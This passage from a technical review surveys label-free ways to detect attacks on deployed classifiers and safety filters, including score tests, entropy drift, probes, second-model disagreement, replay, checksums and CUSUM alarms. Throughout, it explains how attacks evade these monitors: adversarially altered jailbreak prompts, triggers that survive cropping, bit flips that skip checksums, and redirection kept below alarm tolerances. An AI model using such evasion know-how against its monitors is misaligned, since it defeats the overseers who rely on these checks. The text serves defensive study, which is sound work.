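The inputs and outputs are identical in all three columns. Any formula that turns them into an error rate must give the same result each time, so it is wrong for at least two of them. Garg and colleagues make the same point using only covariate shift and label shift, arguing that a method that is right about one will generally be wrong about the other. They say their own accuracy estimator must also fail on some shifts.

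*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* found the same limit in real data on 1.37 million loans made over 11 years. When the experiment changed the loan outcomes but not the applications, the readings of four label-free monitors, which tracked features, scores, entropy and confidence, did not change at all in any window. This was necessarily so, because a fixed model gives the same outputs for the same inputs regardless of loan outcomes.

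A classifier can also fail on new inputs that closely resemble its training inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in its study of how to train a classifier on one kind of data for use on another, with no labels from the second. The inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points are the training data and all have the answer 0, while the even-numbered points are the new data and all have the answer 1. A classifier that always answers 0 is perfect on the training data and always wrong on the new data. Yet the points are so finely interleaved that any stretch of the line contains almost the same number from each set, and the predicted class frequencies are identical.

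Covariate shift holds in this example, but only in an empty sense. No point appears in both sets, so no point's answer has changed.

### Assumptions that make it possible

If covariate shift holds and every kind of current input also occurs in the old labelled data, the owner can estimate the current error rate by reweighting that data. The owner weights each old example by how common its input is now divided by how common it was then, and the weighted share of errors is the estimate. Under label shift, the weights come from class frequencies instead, which the owner can estimate with the method of Lipton and colleagues.

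How well these assumptions hold depends on the attack. Corrupted weights change the model but not the relationship between inputs and correct answers, so reweighting still works if the owner runs the old labelled inputs through the live model again. Error rates measured before the attack would be useless. Altered inputs and triggers are harder because the old data contain no similar examples to reweight.

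Ben-David and colleagues consider two other conditions, that the old and new inputs are similar and that a single classifier from a known family does well on both. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that together they are enough for successful training, and that covariate shift can't replace either. Without labels, an owner can check whether the inputs are similar, but not whether any single classifier does well on both.

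Repeated inputs can also help. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, shows that a labelled test set the model's developer may already have seen gives a sound estimate of accuracy if and only if a small number of distinct inputs make up most of the traffic. Talwar's example is a transit company's chatbot that people keep asking for the price of a monthly pass. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so they don't meet this condition, and such a test doesn't cover the rare inputs an attacker might choose.

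Knowing the general form of the correct rule is not enough to estimate a model's error from unlabelled examples. Suppose two rules of that form agree on every labelled example but differ elsewhere, and the model follows one of them. The model makes no mistakes if its rule is the true one and some if the other is, but its outputs are the same in both cases. Talwar proves that until the labelled examples determine which rule is true, no number of unlabelled examples can reduce the estimation error to zero.

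Fresh labels avoid all these assumptions, provided the owner picks the inputs at random and labels them correctly. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) addresses how to estimate error from a small labelled part of each batch. Even with plain random sampling, about 400 labels are enough to estimate any overall error rate to within 5 percentage points 95% of the time, whether the day's traffic is ten thousand predictions or ten million. In Dahme's data, a sample of that size would contain about 11 trucks, which is enough to show that a network classifies nearly all trucks as cars but too few to measure a modest decline in accuracy on trucks.

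## Signals from scores, internal states and second models

An owner who can't label enough predictions can measure more than class counts. Most classifiers compute a score from internal states before they choose a class, and the owner can measure both the scores and the states. The owner can also compare the model's answers with those of a second model, or with its own earlier answers to the same inputs. These signals need different kinds of access and miss different attacks.

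### Score distributions

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of scores without sorting them into bins. For every possible score x, the owner computes F(x), the share of scores at or below x, once for a clean reference sample and once for the current window. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

K = max |F_now(x) − F_ref(x)|

Suppose 20% of the clean scores are at or below 0.9, but 40% of the current ones are. Then K, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, is at least 0.20. With 100 scores in each sample, chance alone produces a K above 0.19 about 5% of the time, so this change would be just enough to trigger an alarm set at that 5% level.

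A two-class classifier flags an input when its score passes a cut-off, often 0.5. The flagged share is therefore a single point on the curve, whereas the test compares every point. The test can detect scores falling from 0.99 to 0.7, for example, even though no predicted class has changed.

The test is less suitable for rare classes. If an attack changes the scores of 4% of the traffic, no point on the curve can move by more than 0.04. Even with an exactly known reference, the 5% significance threshold is about 1.36/√n, so a gap of 0.04 reaches it only after about 1,150 predictions. If those 4% are messages that a classifier has started to flag, raising its flag rate from 1% to 5%, an alarm at four or more flagged messages in 120 would detect the change 86% of the time and give a false alarm 3% of the time. An owner who has scores should therefore keep counting classes too.

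Statisticians used such tests long before anyone applied them to safety classifiers. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019), an influential comparison of drift detectors, found that performance depended strongly on the kind of shift and on how the detector represented the data (cited in Leong, 2026, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*).

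Leong's own results for safety classifiers fit that finding. The experiment used two classifiers built on DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, and two much larger ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each run gave a classifier 500 harmless prompts and then 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or real attempts to get round a chatbot's rules. The monitor used the first 100 or 200 scores as its reference. When the new prompts were paraphrases, it took an average of 28 prompts to raise an alarm on one DeBERTa classifier and 86 on ShieldGemma. When they were harmful requests with computer-generated attack text at the end, it took 37 on the DeBERTa classifier and 28 on ShieldGemma.

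All 800 runs produced an alarm. Leong counted 694 as detections because the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without the change produced none. The other 106 were false alarms, not missed changes.

This was an easy test, since the reference prompts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful. A score alarm is also weak evidence of harm. One condition used 300 long, otherwise harmless texts with harmful passages hidden in them, but the software passed only the first 1,000 characters of each text to the classifier. In 200 of the texts the harmful passage came later, so the classifier never received it. The monitor still raised alarms in response to the harmless text.

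Ordinary variety in traffic causes false alarms for the same reason. Leong mixed safe prompts from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, and kept only those that DeBERTa scored as harmless. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. An owner can avoid many of these false alarms by taking the reference from traffic with the same mix, but the mix may change again.

A monitor that uses the fooled model's scores can also miss a successful evasion. Leong tested this with 22 harmful prompts that an attacker had altered until DeBERTa scored them as harmless. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs with different seeds and window sizes. Eighteen of the prompts scored about 0.01, much like harmless ones, and the software had cut off the altered ending of the other four. The test was also small for this kind of monitor, because 22 prompts can move the curve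 by at most 0.22 in a window of 100 and 0.11 in a window of 200.

### Entropy drift and altered copies

A classifier with many classes returns a score for each, and the entropy of those scores falls as the model becomes more confident. An owner can compare entropies in the current window with those in a clean sample.

Nguyen and Nguyen compare current entropies with clean ones using the Wasserstein distance. For two samples of equal size, this is the average gap between matching values after each sample is sorted from lowest to highest. If the clean entropies are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and the current ones are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, the gaps are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and the distance is 0.2.

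Another signal is how often the model assigns different classes to an input and a slightly altered copy, such as a cropped or blurred version. Some disagreement is normal, so the owner looks for a change from the rate during clean operation. This requires at least one extra prediction per input.

Nguyen and Nguyen applied both measures to the trigger attack that produced a KL divergence of only 0.006, and to FCA, the more conspicuous class-wide attack. The values are for inputs the attacker was not trying to misdirect.

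| Test set | Entropy drift, trigger attack | Entropy drift, FCA | Change in disagreement, trigger attack | Change in disagreement, FCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.23 | 0.60 | 21.14 | 28.06 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.16 | 0.62 | 15.36 | 19.09 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.24 | 0.60 | 22.29 | 31.07 |

The trigger attack is stealthier than FCA on all three test sets. This doesn't show that it is hard to detect, because an owner would compare current traffic with normal operation, not with another attack. Nguyen and Nguyen do not report how much two unattacked runs differ, either here or for KL divergence.

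A rough calculation suggests that a drift of 0.23 could be easy to detect. If the whole drift is a shift in average entropy, and individual entropies have a standard deviation of 0.5, an owner who knew the clean average would need about 40 predictions to detect the shift with 80% power. As with class frequencies, it is hard to know what an adapting model would have done without the attack.

The disagreement values are harder to interpret because Nguyen and Nguyen do not state their unit. If 21.14 means percentage points of an overall rate, disagreement might have risen from 20% to 41%, and about 35 inputs would be enough to detect the increase. If it measures how many inputs switched between agreement and disagreement, switches in opposite directions could cancel, and the overall rate might hardly change.

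Another of their experiments suggests that these signals contain information that class frequencies lack. On CIFAR-10-C with one trigger, the variant that ignored class frequencies had an entropy drift of 0.245 and a change in disagreement of 20.12. The full attack had much more normal class frequencies but almost the same values, 0.225 and 20.19. A simpler way of combining attack success with normal outputs lowered these values to 0.078 and 5.81, but it succeeded only 38% of the time, compared with 91% for the full attack.

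However, attacks with low values aren't always sophisticated. RTTDP, another class-wide attack, had a lower entropy drift (0.16) and a smaller change in disagreement (18.08) than the trigger attack on CIFAR-10-C. It succeeded on only 23% to 61% of triggered inputs.

An owner should watch for unusually low entropy as well as unusually high entropy. Some adaptation methods discard high-entropy inputs as a precaution, but Nguyen and Nguyen's malicious inputs had lower entropy than ordinary ones, so this filter let them through. But low entropy alone is weak evidence of an attack on an adapting model, because methods such as Tent are designed to lower it.

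Comparing a classifier's outputs for an input and an altered copy can fail in a similar way. If a trigger in the corner of a picture survives cropping, both versions get the same wrong class and appear consistent. When cropping removes the trigger, the two versions get different classes, which gives the owner a possible sign of an attack.

### Accuracy estimates from confidence

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the predictions made with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. The owner of a calibrated classifier can estimate accuracy without labels by averaging its confidence. If 700 predictions have a confidence of 0.95 and 300 have a confidence of 0.70, the estimate is

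0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 87.5%

Garg and colleagues' estimator, average thresholded confidence, relies less on exact calibration. The owner measures the error rate on old labelled data, say 8%, and finds the confidence level that 8% of those predictions fall below. If 14% of current predictions fall below the same level, the estimated error rate is 14%.

Both methods can detect a fall in accuracy when the model's confidence falls too, as it may when there is fog on a camera. But an attack can make a classifier both wrong and confident. If the classifier labels every dog as a cat with a confidence of 0.99, both estimates stay the same or improve while accuracy falls.

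In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu prove that average confidence equals accuracy within each predicted class if the scores are calibrated to current traffic. They note that drift makes the scores less calibrated, so they refit the estimator on new labels after every alarm. This accuracy estimate is therefore most reliable when traffic has not drifted. A rise in the estimated error rate can still be a useful warning, even if the estimate is wrong.

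### Probes on internal states

A probe is a small model that takes another model's internal states as input. Sandoval and Topcu use probes to estimate whether a safety classifier's verdict is wrong. Their main example is Llama Guard 3, which reads a prompt and a chatbot's response and labels the pair safe or unsafe. Just before the verdict, its last layer holds 4,096 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

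The probe learns its weights from labelled examples, so the owner needs labels at the start but not during monitoring. Sandoval and Topcu got these labels from a language model that applied a written safety policy. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of the items in the data set they used for monitoring. They trained separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. In all 60 comparisons, separate probes brought the corrected verdicts closer to the policy than a shared probe did.

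The monitor detects drift by counting verdicts whose estimated probability of being correct is below 0.5, and those below 0.95. It raises an alarm when either count stays above its clean rate for long enough. Each verdict type has its own counts, so the owner also learns whether the classifier seems to be missing harm or blocking too much.

Sandoval and Topcu tested the monitor on ten kinds of harmful material, including fraud, defamation, disinformation and violence, which they had left out of the probes' training. Each campaign began with 2,000 clean items. Over the next 19,000 items, the chance that an item came from the new category rose steadily from zero to 30%. They ran 100 campaigns, ten per category with different random seeds. They compared the probes with two monitors that use only the classifier's scores.

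| Monitor | Campaigns detected | Median attack rate at first alarm | Alarms in 90 clean streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on internal states | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 |
| Average thresholded confidence | not reported | not reported | 90 |

About 420 campaign items had already arrived when the rate reached 11.5%, and about 570 when it reached 13.4%. For individual categories, the median rate at the probes' first alarm ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%. All the first alarms came from "safe" verdicts, which is consistent with these campaigns mostly making the classifier miss harmful material. Sandoval and Topcu built two further campaigns from harmless items that the classifier wrongly blocked. The monitor detected all 20 of these runs from "unsafe" verdicts, at a median rate of 5.7%.

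The probes raised alarms earlier than the score test, but this doesn't prove that internal states are better for detecting drift. Sandoval and Topcu set every threshold to allow false alarms in up to 30% of clean streams. The probes raised false alarms in about 15% and the score test in none, so a lower threshold might have made the score test faster with few extra false alarms. The 90 clean streams are also reshuffled versions of a single stream, so they provide less evidence than 90 separate periods of traffic would.

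This matters most for thresholded confidence. The share of low-confidence items was 6.1% in the data used to set its threshold and 7.3% in the clean traffic that followed. Over 19,000 items, this difference adds about 230 low-confidence items, while chance alone would vary the count by about 33. All 90 streams shared the same mismatch, so the 90 false alarms are closer to one failure than to 90 independent ones. When the allowance was 5% instead of 30% and the threshold was set the same way, the monitor gave false alarms in only 8 of the 90 streams. Sandoval and Topcu report no detection rate for that setting, so the method might still have caught the campaigns.

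Internal states have a clearer advantage in finding which verdicts are wrong. In the same data, probes on Llama Guard 3's internal states found 35% of the harmful items that the classifier had passed, while probes on its score alone found 10%. Sandoval and Topcu explain that the classifier often gives the harm it misses a confident "safe" verdict, so the score contains little sign of the mistake. A score test can show that traffic has changed, but it's much less useful for choosing which items to review.

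Each campaign that Sandoval and Topcu call an attack was a category from an existing data set, and nobody adapted the items to evade the classifier or the probes. An attacker who knew how the probes worked might find harmful inputs that the probes score as correctly handled. Corrupted weights are also untested. They could change the internal states so much that the probes' estimates become meaningless, which might or might not raise the counts.

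The experiment also includes an example of a contaminated baseline. In five sequences of campaigns, Sandoval and Topcu repaired the probes after each alarm and added the latest category to the baseline. Two sequences ended with a campaign that raised no alarm. By then, material from earlier campaigns made up 54% and 43% of their baselines. Without an alarm, nothing was labelled, so an owner would not have known whether either undetected campaign was harmless.

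### Disagreement with a second model

A paired baseline, which compares a deployed model with an exact copy, misses the attack if the same altered input fools both. A second model with different training may not make the same mistake, so the owner gives it the same inputs and records where the two disagree. The owner can flag individual inputs that cause disagreement or track the share of disagreements in a window.

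Leong found that Llama Guard gave the 22 prompts that fooled DeBERTa an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for the reference prompts. The alterations that made the prompts look harmless to DeBERTa had not worked on Llama Guard. But the monitor on Llama Guard's scores raised an alarm in only 14 of 40 runs, because there were so few prompts.

Comparing the two models on each input works much better. In another test, Leong used 49 prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe after an attack. Disagreement with Llama Guard flagged 37 of them. Disagreement with Text-Moderation, which is also based on DeBERTa, flagged 46, the best result. Leong found no strong evidence that a different architecture makes a second model more useful, but four models are too few to rule out an effect.

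General-purpose language models can do the same job. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, flagged 84% of the 49 prompts and 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones. But when attacks are rare, most flags can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. If one message in 10,000 were such an attack, only about one flag in 85 would be real.

An owner must also check that the second model is returning valid scores. Some language models reason at length before they reply, and that reasoning counts towards any limit on output length. With a limit of 16 tokens, the older models o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid score in 100 attempts. If the monitoring software replaces a missing score with a default value, the default will look to the owner like the second model's score.

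Disagreement can't reveal an attack when both models give the same answer. Leong's comparison flagged only 1 of 50 prompts that both models already judged harmful. The first classifier can still block those prompts, but the owner gets no extra sign of an attack. An input that fools both models is more dangerous. When Leong simulated an attacker who could see inside two related models, the attack brought both scores below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts. In a different test, where the attacker tried to avoid disagreement, the monitor stopped the attack on 70% of prompts with one pair of models but on only 30% with another.

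Corrupted weights can make a classifier disagree with a second model much more often. In a test by Abumandour and colleagues, disagreement with a checker half the size of the main model rose from 9% to over 96% of inputs. An alarm that required disagreement on at least three of five inputs would almost never miss such a change, and would go off falsely in about 0.6% of clean groups of five.

This was an easy case, because the corruption was meant to bring accuracy down to chance. Suppose an attack changed only 1% of the main model's answers, chosen at random, and the checker disagreed with every changed answer. The disagreement rate would rise from 9% to 9.9%, and the owner would need about 8,000 predictions to detect the rise with 80% power. That is still fewer than the 18,000 needed to detect, from class frequencies, an attack that redirects 1% of traffic to one of ten equally common classes.

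The checker's designers also intended it to correct errors by rerunning the main model whenever the two disagreed. Rerunning helps with a brief hardware fault, but it did not help here because the corrupted weights were still in memory and produced wrong answers again.

### Replayed inputs and integrity checks

The owner of a model can check whether an attacker has changed the model itself without using live traffic. For example, the owner can store a set of inputs and the model's answers while they still trust the model, then send it the same inputs every hour. An unchanged model should give the same answers, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines, so the owner doesn't need to know whether the original answers were correct.

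If corrupted weights change 1% of answers at random, replaying 300 stored inputs has a 95% chance of revealing at least one changed answer. Comparing scores is more sensitive than comparing classes, since a change in the weights may shift many scores before it changes any class. Replay can still miss a change that affects only inputs with a trigger, unless the stored set includes such an input.

An integrity check examines the stored weights directly. The owner computes a checksum, a short number derived from all the weights' bits, before deployment and recomputes it while the model is running. A good checksum will almost certainly differ if any of these bits has changed, even if the change affects the model's output on only one rare input.

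Abumandour and colleagues point out that many defences protect only the main weights of compressed networks, or only the layers or bits that earlier attacks targeted. These defences leave out small groups of parameters that the network stores at higher precision. In the six image and audio networks the researchers examined, the main weights made up 90% to 99.8% of the parameter bits, but a random error in the small groups did far more damage, so a check that covers 99% of the bits can still miss the most damaging errors.

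A checksum of the weights would also miss the attacks described earlier that change a compiled network's instructions. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing a single bit can make the program skip the checksum comparison, because the code for the check is in the same program.

In the 13 compiled networks that Chen and colleagues examined, an average of 81% of the single-bit changes that reduced accuracy to chance also made the network assign most inputs to the same class. Class frequencies would usually reveal such an attack within a few dozen predictions, even if the attacker had disabled the checksum. But the average for individual networks ranged from 45% to 97%, so an owner can't rely on class frequencies.

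BITSHIELD adds a check on how the network reaches each prediction. It computes the KL divergence between equal scores for all classes and the network's actual scores, then computes the gradients of this divergence with respect to the last layer's weights. It monitors g, the sum of these gradients' absolute values.

Before deployment, the owner records the minimum, average and maximum of g over the training data. The alarm limits lie somewhat outside that range:

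lower limit = minimum − 0.3 × (average − minimum)

upper limit = maximum + 0.3 × (maximum − average)

If g ranged from 2 to 10 in training with an average of 5, the limits would be 1.1 and 11.5. An attack that kept g between them would pass this check.

To make the check harder to disable, BITSHIELD scrambles some of the numbers it needs and uses the checksum of the program's instructions as the key to unscramble them. If an attacker has changed the instructions, the key is wrong and g will probably fall outside the limits. Separate checks before each layer stop the program as soon as they find a mismatch. In tests against attackers who knew the whole design, the defence stopped 97.5% of attacks on average and slowed the network by 2.5%.

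Some attacks change neither the stored weights nor the replayed answers. These include altered inputs and triggers that an attacker implanted before the owner made the reference, which a paired baseline can also miss.

An attack that poisons test-time adaptation through Tent's μ and σ changes no stored weight, and inputs replayed in a separate batch would get their own μ and σ, so their answers would look normal. Lasting damage to γ and β would change the replayed answers, but normal adaptation changes those parameters too. An owner can still run a checksum on all the other weights, which Tent never updates.

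### Access needed and attacks missed

The table compares the signals, assuming the owner has a suitable clean baseline and enough traffic. Every signal that depends on current inputs can also react to harmless changes.

| Signal | Access needed | Attacks it can reveal | Attacks it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score distribution | Scores | Shifts in confidence, even if classes stay the same | Altered inputs that score like clean ones; attacks on very few inputs |
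| Entropy drift | Scores for all classes | Broad changes in confidence, including some poisoned adaptation | Wrong answers with normal confidence |
| Disagreement with altered copies | Extra predictions from the model | Wrong answers that change when the input changes slightly | Triggers that survive the alteration |
| Accuracy estimate from confidence | Scores and old labelled data | Errors that come with low confidence | Confident errors |
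| Probes on internal states | Internal states and labelled examples | New kinds of harmful input that the classifier handles badly | Campaigns like those already in the baseline; possibly inputs designed to evade the probes |
| Disagreement with a second model | Another model and the computing power to run it | Inputs that fool only one model; severely corrupted weights | Inputs that fool both models |
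| Replayed fixed inputs | Stored inputs and the model's earlier answers | Corrupted weights that change those answers | Altered inputs; triggers absent from the stored set; temporary effects within a batch |
| Integrity check | Stored weights and program code | Changes to any bits that the check covers | Altered inputs; triggers implanted before the reference; temporary effects within a batch |

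## Turning the statistic into an alarm

An owner who tests class frequencies every hour at the 5% level can expect about 1.2 false alarms a day. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate among the tests. An owner who accepts one false alarm a year on average, over 8,760 hourly tests, would run each test at about the 0.011% level. With ten classes, this roughly doubles the threshold, from 16.92/(2n) to 33.4/(2n).

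The stricter threshold also makes attacks harder to detect. In a window of 1,000 predictions, the chance of detecting the toy example's 5% redirection falls from 90% to about 30%. If the attack continues, the owner can test again every hour and will detect it after about three hours on average. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found the same trade-off in simulated 30-day monitoring periods, where the correction greatly reduced false alarms but often made detectors less sensitive.

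Testing more often causes more false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied language models that grade the output of other models. A common way to monitor such a grader is to compare its recent scores with human ones each time a new score arrives. At the 5% level, this method raised an alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. If the owner repeats an ordinary test on all the data as it accumulates, a false alarm is certain eventually.

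### The cumulative-sum test

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, adds up evidence from one prediction to the next. The owner first chooses an attack to look for. Let p be a class's usual share and q its share under that attack. After each prediction, the owner updates a running sum W using the shares of the predicted class:

W = max(0, previous W + ln(q/p))

The toy attack raises "cat" from 10% to 14.5% of predictions, so each "cat" adds ln(0.145/0.1) = 0.372 to the sum, and any other prediction subtracts 0.051. On clean traffic the average step is −0.009, so the sum, which can't go negative, stays near zero. Under attack the average step is +0.010, which is the KL divergence D(q‖p).

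The owner raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold. According to Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, a threshold of ln γ guarantees that clean traffic produces at least γ predictions, on average, before a false alarm. The detection delay, the number of predictions between the start of an attack and the alarm, is then roughly

detection delay ≈ ln γ / D(q‖p)

| Average predictions between false alarms | Threshold | Delay, divergence 0.010 | Delay, divergence 0.006 |
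|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 920 | 1,500 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 1,150 | 1,900 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 1,380 | 2,300 |
| 10 million | 16.1 | 1,610 | 2,700 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection of the toy attack by only about 230 predictions. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes the statistician Gary Lorden's 1971 proof that no test has a much shorter worst-case delay when false alarms are very rare. A single-window test needs 780 predictions rather than 1,150, but its 5% false-alarm rate means one false alarm per 15,600 predictions.

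These delays assume that predictions are independent, that the owner knows p and q exactly, and that the attack starts abruptly and continues. Real traffic tends to break the first two assumptions. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014), which applies the test to disease surveillance, warns that real proportions usually vary more than they would if draws were independent, so false alarms may be more common than calculated. It suggests a model that lets the underlying proportions vary.

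A wrong guess about q can keep the test from detecting a failure. If the toy classifier gets stuck on "cat", the sum passes 11.5 after 31 predictions. If it gets stuck on "dog", every prediction lowers the sum and the alarm never sounds, even though 90% of the answers are wrong. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that, in monitoring generally, a badly chosen alternative can leave a test powerless.

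An owner who doesn't know the attack's target class can run ten sums, one for each class. Adding ln 10, or 2.3, to the threshold keeps the same guarantee on false alarms and lengthens the detection delay from 1,150 predictions to about 1,380. *Nonparametric Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Detecting Arbitrary Distributional Changes* (2017) describes an adaptive test for changes whose form isn't specified in advance.

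### Tests that remain valid at every look

The cumulative-sum test will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. Some other tests limit the chance of ever raising one. They track the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and, before each prediction, divides all the money among the classes. If the gambler bets a fraction r of the money on the class that the model then predicts, and that class has a baseline share of p, the gambler's money is multiplied by r/p.

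If the baseline is correct, the average factor is

Σ p × (r/p) = Σ r = 1

so no betting strategy makes money on average. Mathematicians call a process whose expected next value equals its current value a martingale. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. An owner who raises an alarm at $20 can therefore check after every prediction, forever, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

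If the toy attack starts immediately and the gambler bets according to q, reaching $20 takes about (ln 20)/0.010, or 300, predictions. But if the attack starts after 10,000 clean predictions, the gambler has already lost nearly everything and needs about 9,300 more predictions to recover and reach $20. The cumulative-sum test avoids this delay. Its sum is the logarithm of the same gambler's wealth, except that the gambler receives enough money to return to $1 whenever the wealth falls below that. These top-ups also make a false alarm certain if the test runs long enough.

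The test in Lindon and Malek's *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) does not require knowing q. It in effect spreads bets over all possible class shares, then shifts them towards the shares seen in the data. In simulations without any change, it gave 37 false alarms, compared with 654 for an ordinary chi-squared test repeated as the data grew.

Learning the shares takes time. With ten classes and no initial preference among possible shares, detecting the toy attack takes about 2,400 predictions instead of 300, by a rough calculation. Lindon and Malek suggest starting with bets close to the baseline when the owner expects small changes.

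The same method gives a confidence sequence for each class share, which is a series of ranges with at least a 95% chance of containing the true share at every moment. An owner can raise an alarm when the baseline falls outside the current range, and can use the range to see how large the change might be.

### Why the alarm needs a tolerance

Lindon and Malek prove that, in the long run, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth grows at a rate equal to the KL divergence between the true shares and the baseline. Any difference, however small, will therefore trigger an alarm eventually. This helps if only an attack can change the shares, but in real traffic the shares are never exactly constant.

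If every class share ordinarily moved by just 2% of its value, a daily test on a million predictions would raise an alarm every day.

The problem appeared in Lindon and Malek's data on people signing up for a streaming service. When they assumed a constant sign-up rate, the ranges they estimated for it at different times had no value in common, so no single rate fitted the data. They solved this by comparing two versions of the sign-up process running at the same time on randomly chosen visitors, since changes over time affected both.

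A monitor can also react to a change that does no harm. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) changed the mix of people in medical spending data after 500 test cases. The model's prediction ranges still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended, but a standard betting monitor raised an alarm. Their own monitor raised no alarm. It reweights its reference data to match the new mix and bets only against changes that the reweighting can't account for.

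On three data sets with harmful changes, the monitor raised an alarm after 116 to 190 cases on average, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one. Weakening the guarantee to an average of at least 20,000 cases between false alarms shortened the delays by 12% to 18%. However, this monitor needs the correct answer for every case. The only label-free part of WATCH tracks the inputs, so it would miss corrupted weights and can't show by itself whether a change is harmful.

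An owner who has only class frequencies can base the tolerance on past variation, for example by choosing a divergence exceeded on only 1% of several hundred days presumed clean. If the future resembles the past and no attack was under way on those days, ordinary change should cause a false alarm about once every 100 days.

This tolerance also lets an attacker change some predictions undetected. If the threshold is 0.006 and the service makes a million balanced ten-class predictions a day, an attacker can redirect about 3.8% of them to one class without exceeding the threshold. That changes about 34,000 answers a day, since about a tenth of the redirected predictions would have been in that class anyway.

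The cumulative-sum test has a built-in tolerance. In the toy example, the sum tends to rise only while "cat" makes up more than 12.1% of predictions. If that share sometimes reaches 13% for ordinary reasons, the owner has to design the test for a stronger attack, and the test may then never detect the weaker one.

### How many alarms are real

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose an owner runs one test a week at the 5% level, and a one-week attack occurs every two years. The 52 tests produce about 2.6 false alarms a year. If the test detects 80% of attacks, it produces 0.4 real alarms a year, so only 0.4/(2.6 + 0.4), or about 13%, of its alarms are real.

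A stricter threshold improves this share but misses more attacks. These figures are for ten classes and an attack just large enough to be detected 80% of the time at the 5% level.

| False-alarm rate per test | Attacks detected | False alarms a year | Real alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 2.6 | 0.40 | 13% |
| 1% | 59% | 0.52 | 0.29 | 36% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 49% |

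If attacks last two weeks, the owner can keep the 5% level but act only after two alarms in a row. Chance alone would produce such a double alarm about 0.13 times a year, and the owner would still detect 64% of attacks, so about 71% of double alarms would be real. Requiring a second alarm is much less useful for ruling out ordinary change, because a shift in customers' habits usually lasts more than a week too.

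### Testing parts of the traffic

An attack on one customer, camera or region may not show up in a statistic computed over all traffic. Suppose a service makes 100,000 predictions a day, 1,000 of them for one customer, and an attack redirects 5% of that customer's predictions. The attack then redirects 50 predictions a day, or only 0.05% of the total.

The redirected share is 100 times as large in the customer's slice as in the whole traffic, so the divergence there is about 10,000 times as large. The slice has a hundredth of the predictions, so the test statistic, 2n · D, is about 100 times as large. A daily test of the slice at the 5% level would detect this attack 90% of the time. The same test on the whole traffic would raise an alarm less than 6% of the time, barely above the 5% expected without an attack.

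The owner doesn't know which slice to test, though. With 100 slices and a Bonferroni correction, each test has a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, and the chance of detecting the attack falls to about 43%. That is still far better than testing only the total.

Slicing is worse than testing all traffic together at detecting an attack spread thinly across every slice. If the attack redirected 0.5% of predictions in each slice, the whole-traffic test would detect it more than 90% of the time, but no single slice would show much evidence of it. Owners should therefore run the whole-traffic test as well as the per-slice tests.

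Li found a similar benefit from slicing when monitoring scores from language models. When quality fell mildly in one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, even when a stronger model checked 30% of the items. Monitoring each topic separately, with a Bonferroni correction, detected it with the same amount of checking.

### Monitors that estimate errors

To avoid alarms over harmless changes, some monitors track an estimate of the error rate. They build on *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021), which assumes that labels are available. The monitor in that paper keeps a lower confidence limit on the average error since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when this limit exceeds the upper confidence limit on the original error by more than a chosen tolerance.

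Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the labels with a second model that predicts the classifier's error on each input. Its predictions are poor, so they use them only to sort inputs into low and high expected error. They choose the cut-off on old labelled data so that fewer than 20% of the inputs sorted as high-error actually have low error. After deployment, the monitor tracks the share of inputs whose predicted error is above the cut-off.

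In tests with artificial changes to four data sets, this monitor detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Amoukou and colleagues also trained models to predict income from one US state's 2014 census data and tested them on other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful changes, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The changes began at prediction 3,300, and its average detection came about 430 predictions later.

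The false-alarm guarantee assumes that low-error inputs don't land above the cut-off more often than before. A bigger weakness for detecting silent attacks is that the second model takes only the inputs. If an attacker corrupts the main model's weights, the second model's predictions and the monitor's estimate stay the same.

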